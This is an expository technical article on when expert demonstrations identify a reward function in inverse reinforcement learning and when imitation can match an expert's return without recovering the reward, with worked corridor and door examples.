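# When expert demonstrations determine a reward function, and when an imitator can match the expert without one

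## The problem: what is observed, what is assumed and what is to be recovered

Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning are branches of machine learning that start from the same kind of data. An observer repeatedly sees the situation an expert faces and the action the expert takes, but never sees a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the expert was pursuing. Imitation learning tries to produce behaviour that does as well as the expert's, even if the expert's goal remains unknown.

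Typical observers in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) include a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter. Each has a log of decisions and wants to learn something the log does not contain. How much they can learn depends on what they want to know and what they are willing to assume.

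### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$, both finite here for simplicity. For example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and repeatedly had to decide whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state could be the mileage on the engine, and the actions are keep and replace.

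The transition law $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on earlier states or actions. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. For Zurcher it would be minus the running cost when he keeps the engine and minus the price of a new one when he replaces it. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 that arrives after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

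A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The expected return $J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$ averages this over the chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. The value function is the expected return from a given state onward,

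$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,],$$

and the action-value function is the expected return from taking action $a$ once and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest action value. Its value function $V^*$ is the unique solution of Bellman's equation, $V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \,\big]$.

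An optimal expert's behaviour shows which action has the higher $Q$, but $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of the state the action leads to. When Zurcher replaces an engine, it may be because new engines are cheap or because later breakdowns are expensive. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the field.

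One more quantity belongs here. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers add up to 1. Swapping the order of the sums turns the expected return into

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

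The expected return now depends on the policy only through $d^\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward, which makes imitation possible even when the reward is unknown.

### What goes in and what comes out

Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning on the expert's state-action pairs to learn a policy that predicts the action from the state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it does not assume the expert's actions are optimal. It also does not need the transition law.

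Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The observer supplies that behaviour and the whole decision process apart from its reward, along with a reward class and a behavioural model. The reward class is the set of reward functions the observer considers possible, and the behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns a reward into the expert's behaviour. An observer who wants a policy must then maximise the inferred reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most algorithms as alternating between adjusting the reward to explain the expert better and adjusting the policy to achieve a higher return under the current reward.

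Much depends on the model of the expert's behaviour. The simplest model assumes the expert chooses optimally. Cao and colleagues note that such an expert would typically use a single action in each state. In real logs, people do different things in what looks like the same situation, so much of the literature assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus and thus takes better actions more often but not always.

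Another usual assumption is that the observer sees everything the expert acts on. This fails when a physician judges from a patient's face how ill the patient is and prescribes accordingly. The patient's appearance is not recorded, but the severity it reveals affects both the prescription and the recovery, so severity is an unobserved confounder.

### Identifiability is not estimation error

An observer can fail to find the reward because the log is too short, or because several rewards fit the log equally well however long it gets. Identifiability concerns the second problem, so its definition assumes infinite data.

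When the environment and the behavioural model are fixed, each reward $r$ in the class produces a behaviour $\pi_r$. The reward is identifiable if no two rewards in the class produce the same behaviour. It is identifiable up to X, such as an added constant, if any two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ only by X. If the expert is perfectly optimal, one reward may produce several behaviours, because it may have several optimal policies. The object to study is then the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal.

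Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to separate the statistical part of the problem from the rest. Suppose the expert visits every state and tries every action there infinitely often. Among the visits to state $s$, the share in which the expert took action $a$ converges to $\pi(a \mid s)$. The shares of the next states that follow each action converge to the transition law in the same way. If the true probability of an action is 0.7 and the choices are independent, the standard error of the share is about 0.046 after 100 visits and 0.0046 after 10,000. In the limit the observer knows both the policy and the transition law exactly, and the remaining question is which rewards yield this policy in this environment. If two rewards do, they give the data the same distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart, as Kang stresses, and collecting more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't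 help.

The two problems meet in practice because one natural way to estimate a reward from a finite log is to estimate the policy first, and errors in the policy then carry over into the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to control these errors, but it must first address identifiability. Potential shaping, which changes a reward by a function of the current state minus its discounted expected value at the next state, leaves the behaviour unchanged. Many rewards therefore fit the same behaviour, and the error of an estimated reward has no definite meaning until one of them is chosen as the reference. The paper chooses a canonical reward by a least-squares criterion and measures error against it.

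### Reward, policy or return

People who speak of learning from demonstrations may have any of three goals in mind, and the conditions for reaching them differ.

Recovering the reward, at least up to some harmless difference such as an added constant, requires identifiability as well as enough data. Recovering the expert's policy means learning $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the states the expert visits. That takes data from those states and, in principle, neither a reward class nor a behavioural model. Matching the expert's return means finding a policy $\hat\pi$ whose imitation gap

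$$J_{r^*}(\pi^E) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$$

is zero or negative, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi^E$ the expert's policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this condition as the definition of an imitating policy. Since the observer does not know $r^*$, a guarantee has to cover every reward in the class.

An imitator that recovers the expert's policy also matches the expert's return, provided it sees what the expert sees and acts in the same environment. An observer who recovers the reward and knows the transition law can compute an optimal policy, which earns at least as much as the expert and more if the expert makes mistakes. However, an imitator can match the return without recovering the policy, and an observer can have an optimal policy without recovering the reward. It therefore makes sense to score imitation and reward recovery separately, as *Fast Rates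 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. It measures imitation by how far the imitator's distribution of trajectories is from the expert's, and reward recovery by an error in the reward's parameters. The natural weighting for that error gives little weight to parameter changes that barely affect the fit.

An example with a single state shows how far apart the goals can be. The expert chooses between two doors, left and right, and then returns to the same choice, forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert always goes right. The table lists four of the infinitely many rewards under which this is optimal. Its last column concerns a change of environment discussed later.

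| Reward for right | Reward for left | Expert's return | Best door after a toll of 0.5 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | right (0.5 against 0) |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | right (99.5 against 0) |
| 5 | 4.9 | 50 | left (4.9 against 4.5) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | left (0 against −0.5) |

The log is "right" repeated forever in every row, so the observer cannot recover the reward from it and learns only that going right is at least as good as going left. But an imitator that always goes right earns exactly what the expert earns in each row, and would do so in any row added, so the imitation gap is zero.

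The zero reward in the bottom row explains the expert's behaviour, so an inverse reinforcement learning method could output it without making any error. Cao and colleagues mention constant rewards as a pathological case because every action is optimal under them. A planning algorithm that receives the zero reward may return the policy of going left forever, which loses the whole return of 10 if the true reward is the one in the top row. So finding *a* reward that explains the behaviour does not by itself achieve any of the three goals.

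An imitator can also match the expert's return without matching its policy. Suppose a middle door is added, and the observer knows that it opens into the same room as the right-hand door and gives the same reward. An imitator that always takes the middle door never does what the expert does, but its imitation gap is still zero. The knowledge that makes this possible comes from the reward class, not from the demonstrations.

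Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that something similar is possible well beyond toy cases. Their algorithm estimates the expert's reward as it runs. They proved that after a small number of iterations it outputs a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

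### Why anyone needs the reward itself

Matching the return is much easier than recovering the reward, but the reward is still useful because the environment may change. If a toll of 0.5 is added to the right-hand door, the expert keeps going right under the rewards in the top two rows and switches to the left under the other two. A cloned policy goes right in every case, so in the bottom two rows it mispredicts the expert and gets a lower return than the expert would. The old log could not reveal this difference, because the four rewards were interchangeable before the toll was added.

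Economists call this point the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change systematically when their conditions change, so a change in government policy alters the regularities on which an economic model was built. Cao and colleagues apply this argument to rewards. A reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour may be enough for imitation in the current environment, but to predict what the agent will do in a different one, the observer needs the specific reward the agent faces.

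Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences from how people bought and traded cars under the high tax, then used those estimates to compute the outcome under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would together leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. If other preferences fitted the high-tax behaviour equally well but implied a different response to a cut, researchers could not detect the mistake from the data alone. Rawat and Rust also concede that models without preferences can predict the effects of some policy changes if the policy has varied enough in the past. A reward is therefore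 most needed for predicting the effects of changes that have no precedent.

In machine learning, the change is more often to a new place or task. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. Any other reward that led to the same recommendations would have produced the same improvement, so the improvement is no evidence that the parameters describe what travellers want.

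### A short history

Control theorists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, tried to recover the criterion of a control problem from its constraints and an optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be recovered from optimal policies. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is an early example of their dynamic discrete choice models. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the standard version of these models and the soft-optimal expert of machine learning generate the same behaviour from the same reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning, and Cao and colleagues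 credit him with observing then that it is ill-posed. Two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presents three algorithms and characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy and identified it as the key issue in every version of the problem they treated.

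## Rewards that fit a perfectly optimal expert

Suppose the expert never makes a mistake, and the observer knows the expert's policy and the transition law exactly. For a finite environment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses a set of linear inequalities to describe all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry for each of the $n$ states. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose row $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state, relabelling the actions state by state if necessary. The expert's value function then satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so

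$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where the inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1.

By Bellman's equation, the policy is optimal exactly when the expert could not gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to the policy. For every state $s$ and every other action $a$, this means

$$R(s) + \gamma (P_{a_1} V)(s) \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma (P_a V)(s).$$

The immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same on both sides and cancels, and so does $\gamma$ if it is positive. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

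$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

The inequality holds entry by entry, so with $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ linear inequalities in which only $R$ is unknown.

As an example, take three rooms in a row and two actions, "right" and "stay". Going right in room 3 leaves the expert in room 3. The expert always goes right, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In room 3 the two actions have the same effect, so that room adds no constraint. The other two rooms give

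$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1\,R_2 + 0.9\,R_3 \ge R_1.$$

The rewards $(0,\ 0.9,\ 1)$ and $(0.5,\ -1,\ 1)$ both satisfy these inequalities, and under both the expert walks through the middle room to get to room 3. The middle room is nearly as good as room 3 under the first reward, but it is the worst of the three rooms under the second.

If $R$ satisfies the inequalities, so does any non-negative multiple of $R$, and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. It always contains every constant reward, including zero, because each row of $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ sums to 1 and any constant cancels when one matrix is subtracted from the other. Sometimes constant rewards are the only solutions, as when an expert keeps moving between two rooms even though it could have stayed in either. Each room's value must then be at least as high as the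 other's, so the two rooms must have equal rewards.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) treats each inequality as a point in space and a reward as a plane through the origin with all the points on one side. It distinguishes problems where no non-zero reward works, problems where some reward makes the policy optimal but only with ties, and problems where some reward makes it strictly optimal. Taken literally, the first case cannot arise, because constant rewards always work. The second case is borderline and matters in practice, because a slight error in the estimated transition law can push such a problem to either side.

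### Picking one reward from the cone

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but not rewards arbitrarily close to it: $(0, 0, 0.001)$ passes in the corridor. Ng and Russell instead used a linear programme that looks for the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big[(P_{a_1} - P_a) V\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

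subject to their condition and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. The bound is necessary because the margin would otherwise grow without limit as the reward grew. The penalty with weight $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

In the corridor with $R_{\max} = 1$, the sum of the margins is $1.9R_3 - 0.9R_2 - R_1$, and the solution depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
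|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 0.9 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rewards imply different behaviour if room 3 closed. An expert in room 1 would move to room 2 under the reward in the second row and would be indifferent under the others. The reward $(0.5, -1, 1)$ fits the observed behaviour equally well, but the programme never returns it. Under that reward, the expert would stay in room 1.

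*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, suggests setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold above which the programme returns the zero reward, here 1.9. This rule determines $\lambda$, but it gives no reason to think that the expert's own reward is sparse or penalises mistakes as heavily as possible. Komanduru and Honorio describe both parts of the objective as choices made to get a unique solution.

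Their own programme finds the smallest reward, measured by the sum of absolute values, that satisfies every inequality with a margin of at least 1. In the corridor, leaving out room 3, where the actions do not differ, it returns $(-0.1,\ 0,\ 1)$, which differs from the earlier answers. Its advantage is a guarantee when the transition laws are estimated. Suppose some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every inequality with margin $\beta$, and every state can be reached in one step from the start with at least some minimum probability. Then on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples are enough for the programme's reward to make the expert's policy optimal in the true environment, with high probability. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that at least on the order of $n \log n$ samples are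 necessary. Both results count any reward that generates the right policy as a success.

### Potential shaping and scaling

One large family of harmless changes was worked out for a different purpose. Designers of learning agents often add bonuses to a reward to guide the agent towards a goal, and they need to know which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered with potential shaping. Choose any function $g$ of the state and replace the reward $r$ with

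$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s').$$

To see why this is harmless, follow one trajectory and add up the changes, using the next state that actually occurs in place of the average over next states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\, g(s_t) - \gamma\, g(s_{t+1}) \,\big] = g(s_0) - \gamma^T g(s_T).$$

The amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, leaving only the first amount added and the last amount subtracted. The last amount, $\gamma^T g(s_T)$, goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the return changes by $g(s_0)$, which is fixed before the expert acts. Every action value in state $s$ rises by the same $g(s)$, so the differences between actions don't change, and neither do the optimal policies.

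Shaping can make a reward look very different. If we start from $(0, 0, 1)$ in the corridor and set $g$ to 5 in room 2 and 0 elsewhere, the new reward is $-4.5$ for walking from room 1 into room 2 and 5 for leaving room 2 to the right. After one step of discounting, the 5 is worth 4.5, so the two cancel. The new reward suggests that the expert dislikes entering the middle room, yet the behaviour is identical. A bonus for entering a room, with no matching penalty for leaving, would instead reward an agent for going in and out repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

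Positive scaling multiplies the reward, and therefore every return, by some $c > 0$, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any transformation other than shaping and positive scaling may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment, as an observer who knows the transition law does.

### All the changes that preserve optimal behaviour

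Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change that preserves the optimal policies of a known environment. They assume an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that ties are visible. Choose any function $\Psi$ of the state to serve as the new value function. A new reward $r'$ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when, for some $\Psi$,

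$$r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \Psi(s') \;\le\; \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for the rest. This is Bellman's equation with $\Psi$ as its solution. It covers shaping and scaling, but it also allows the cost of each mistake to change independently of the others. In the corridor, staying in room 1 could cost the expert 0.01 or 1,000. Optimal behaviour shows which actions are worse and never by how much.

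If we assume the expert uses every optimal action, then an expert who avoids some actions cannot have the zero reward, because that reward makes every action optimal. If we think the expert might instead settle ties by habit, the strict inequalities become weak ones and the zero reward is possible again.

Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, which adds another kind of ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching each state has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for reaching one and nothing for reaching the other. Behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish the two rewards, but their expected values differ if the probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward can be chosen to have any expected value in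 the new environment while keeping the same action values in the old one. This ambiguity disappears when rewards depend only on state and action.

The paper then uses these results to compare kinds of data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. In the table below, each source is at least as ambiguous as the one above it. A trajectory fragment is a finite stretch of states and actions. The noisy comparisons come from a judge who errs more often when the returns of two fragments are close.

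| What the observer learns from unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| The action values $Q$ | How reward is split among the possible next states |
| The policy of a soft-optimal expert | The same, plus potential shaping |
| The policy of an optimal expert who takes all optimal actions | Every change that preserves the optimal policies |
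| Trajectories of that optimal expert | The same, plus nearly anything in states the expert never visits |

In the bottom row the reward in unvisited states is free except in one respect: it must not make it worthwhile to go there.

The noise in the top row is an advantage because how often the judge errs shows how close two returns are. A judge who never errs reveals only their order. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't settle whether an even chance of A or C is better than getting B for certain, and the best policy in a random environment may depend on that. Other pairs of sources cannot be ranked. Action values rule out shaping but leave open how reward is split among next states, while the returns of whole episodes settle that split but leave shaping open, so combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

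By the same test, a source is good enough for computing something if all the rewards it cannot separate give the same answer. An optimal expert's trajectories rank near the bottom of the ordering, but they are still good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. They are a poor basis for computing almost anything that depends on the size of the reward.

### Estimating the whole set

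An observer can report every reward that fits the expert's behavior and let whoever uses the result choose among them, instead of choosing one by convention. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. They studied how errors about the expert and the environment affect the reward, and in turn a policy learned from it in a new setting.

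The feasible reward set has a simple explicit form. Over a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, a reward is feasible if and only if it equals

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \;-\; A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\}$$

for some functions $V_h$ and some $A_h \ge 0$, with $V_{H+1} = 0$. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping applied to the zero reward, and $A$ is a penalty on actions the expert avoids. So every reward that explains an optimal expert consists of shaping plus penalties for the roads not taken.

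In practice the observer estimates the expert's policy and the transition law, then computes the set from the estimates. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small if every reward in either set lies close to some reward in the other. They restrict rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and prove that

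$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ combines the error in the transition law with the error about which actions the expert ever takes, weighting both by the number of steps left. How often the expert takes an action doesn't matter, because a perfectly optimal expert takes an action only if it is optimal. But overlooking a rare action is a serious error, as it adds at least 1 to $\rho$ however rare the action is.

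They also prove how many samples the task needs. If the observer can query the environment and the expert in any state, any method that estimates the set to within $\epsilon$ with failure probability at most $\delta$ needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order at least

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by eight, and with many states, doubling their number multiplies it by about four.

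Stronger assumptions about the reward shrink the set of compatible rewards, but they can also make it unstable. In a version of an example from Metelli and colleagues, the expert takes a gamble that leads to state $x$ with probability slightly above one half and to state $y$ otherwise, and refuses an even gamble between the same two states. If the reward depends only on the state, then $x$ must be at least as good as $y$. But if a tiny estimation error puts the probability just below one half, $y$ must be at least as good as $x$. The reward that gives 1 to $x$ and −1 to $y$ is in the true set, but every reward in the estimated set differs from it by at least 1 at $x$ or $y$, no matter how small the error. Metelli and colleagues show similar jumps for rewards that do not change over time and for rewards that must make every mistake worse than the optimal action by some minimum amount.

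The assumption that the observer can ask about any state is a strong one. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) noted that when the observer instead collects samples of the environment, no published algorithm could handle large state spaces. They studied environments whose transition law is linear in known features.

If the expert never takes a particular action, a fixed log doesn't record where it leads, so an observer who doesn't already know the transition law cannot compute the feasible set. For example, room 1 of the corridor might have an extra door that the expert never opens. If the door leads back to room 1, it adds no constraint. If it leads to room 3, the expert's choice not to use it implies that room 2 is at least as good as room 3, which together with $R_3 \ge R_2$ makes the two equal. So $(0, 1, 1)$ fits wherever the door leads,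 while $(0, 0, 1)$ fits only for some destinations. Seeing where the door leads could help the observer decide whether $(0, 0, 1)$ fits. Zhao, Wang and Bai, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), analyse how much data the offline problem requires when the algorithm applies a penalty to poorly covered parts of the environment.

### Imperfect demonstrators who declare how imperfect they are

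An optimal expert avoids most actions, so its behaviour doesn't reveal how bad they are. Someone who makes mistakes can supply part of that information if the observer knows roughly how much reward the mistakes lose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues showed that adding such people's data to an optimal expert's shrinks the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues study the case with no optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

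Each demonstrator $k$ comes with an occupancy measure $d^k$ and a declared level $\epsilon^k$, an upper bound on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. To make the levels comparable, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Write $r \cdot d$ for the reward averaged over the occupancy measure $d$, which is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The shortfall is then

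$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d^k) = \max_{d}\, r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d^k,$$

where $d$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. A reward is in demonstrator $k$'s set if the shortfall is at most $\epsilon^k$, and the method keeps the rewards that are in every demonstrator's set. All the constraints are linear once the programme includes an auxiliary function $v$ with $v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$ for every state and action. Any such $v$ is at least as high as the optimal value function everywhere, so it suffices to check that the demonstrator's return is within $\epsilon^k$ of $v$ averaged over starting states and multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

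As long as the declared levels are true upper bounds under every reward the observer hopes to recover, adding a demonstrator can only remove wrong rewards. It removes at least one exactly when the new demonstrator's declared level is lower than their largest shortfall under the rewards still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check but demanding. The set shrinks if the declared level is below p/n, where p is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on state-action pairs nobody has visited before and n is the number of pairs already visited. With 400 visited pairs and a new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on new ones, the level would have to be below 0.0005 to meet this condition. They attribute the low threshold to the scale of the rewards, which average only 1 divided by the number of state-action pairs.

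The goal is to recover the feasible set of an unobserved optimal expert with occupancy measure $d^*$. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the largest shortfall of $d^*$ under any remaining reward. One of their guarantees bounds this error by the distance from $d^*$ to a weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the same weighted average of their declared levels. The bound is useful when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal.

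Their other guarantee works even if every demonstrator is poor. Take a wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal and a demonstrator whose shortfall under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the declared level. Suppose also that $d^*$ beats this demonstrator by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^k) = \mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^*) + \tilde r \cdot (d^* - d^k) \;>\; \delta + r' \cdot (d^* - d^k) \;=\; \delta + \mathrm{SubOpt}(r', d^k) \;\ge\; \epsilon^k,$$

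so the demonstrator's constraint excludes $\tilde r$. If every such wrong reward meets a demonstrator like this, the error is at most $\delta$.

The argument depends heavily on the declared levels, because a level that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is too generous makes the constraint too loose for the proof to work. Yet measuring a shortfall would require knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while watching validation performance, but their theory doesn't cover levels chosen that way.

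Intersecting the sets also doesn't remove uninformative rewards. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so that reward stays in the intersection however many demonstrators there are. To pick a useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. Like Ng and Russell's margin, this choice is a convention, although the baseline adds some outside information.

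They tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, using 100 trajectories and a level of 0.1 for each demonstrator. The comparison method fitted a soft-optimal model to all the data together. The table shows the shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
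|---|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer knows one more shortcut than the last | Intersected sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Soft-optimal model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Intersected sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Soft-optimal model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half is more informative because none of its demonstrators is close to optimal, yet the method still nearly recovers a reward that fits the best behaviour. The soft-optimal model barely improves because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared detours. Some of the method's advantage may come from the baseline policy used to select the reward.

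Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the other four. The fine-tuned model preferred the correct answer to an answer with at most one error in 63.7% of comparisons when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. The soft-optimal baseline averaged 32.3%, below the 50% a constant reward would get. Kim and colleagues tested only how the model ranked answers and did not train a policy on the scores.

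## What an expert's imperfect choices reveal

Unlike a perfectly optimal expert, one who sometimes takes a worse action reveals how much worse it is, if the observer knows how the size of a mistake relates to how often the expert makes it. The soft-optimal model specifies this relationship.

### The soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour:

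$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ in a state is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's choices there. It is zero if the expert always takes the same action, and largest if the expert takes all actions equally often. The number $\lambda > 0$ sets how much reward the expert will give up for higher entropy.

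Let $V(s)$ be the highest total, bonuses included, that the expert can expect from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ as before. In each state the expert picks the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)Q(s,a) + \lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives $Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \lambda - \eta = 0$. So $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Putting this back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equation and the policy:

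$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the largest $Q$ by at most $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the smoothed maximum becomes the ordinary one and the expert becomes optimal. As $\lambda$ grows, the expert gets closer to choosing every action with equal probability.

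### Why frequencies carry more information than a best action

Taking logarithms of the policy for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state removes $V(s)$:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

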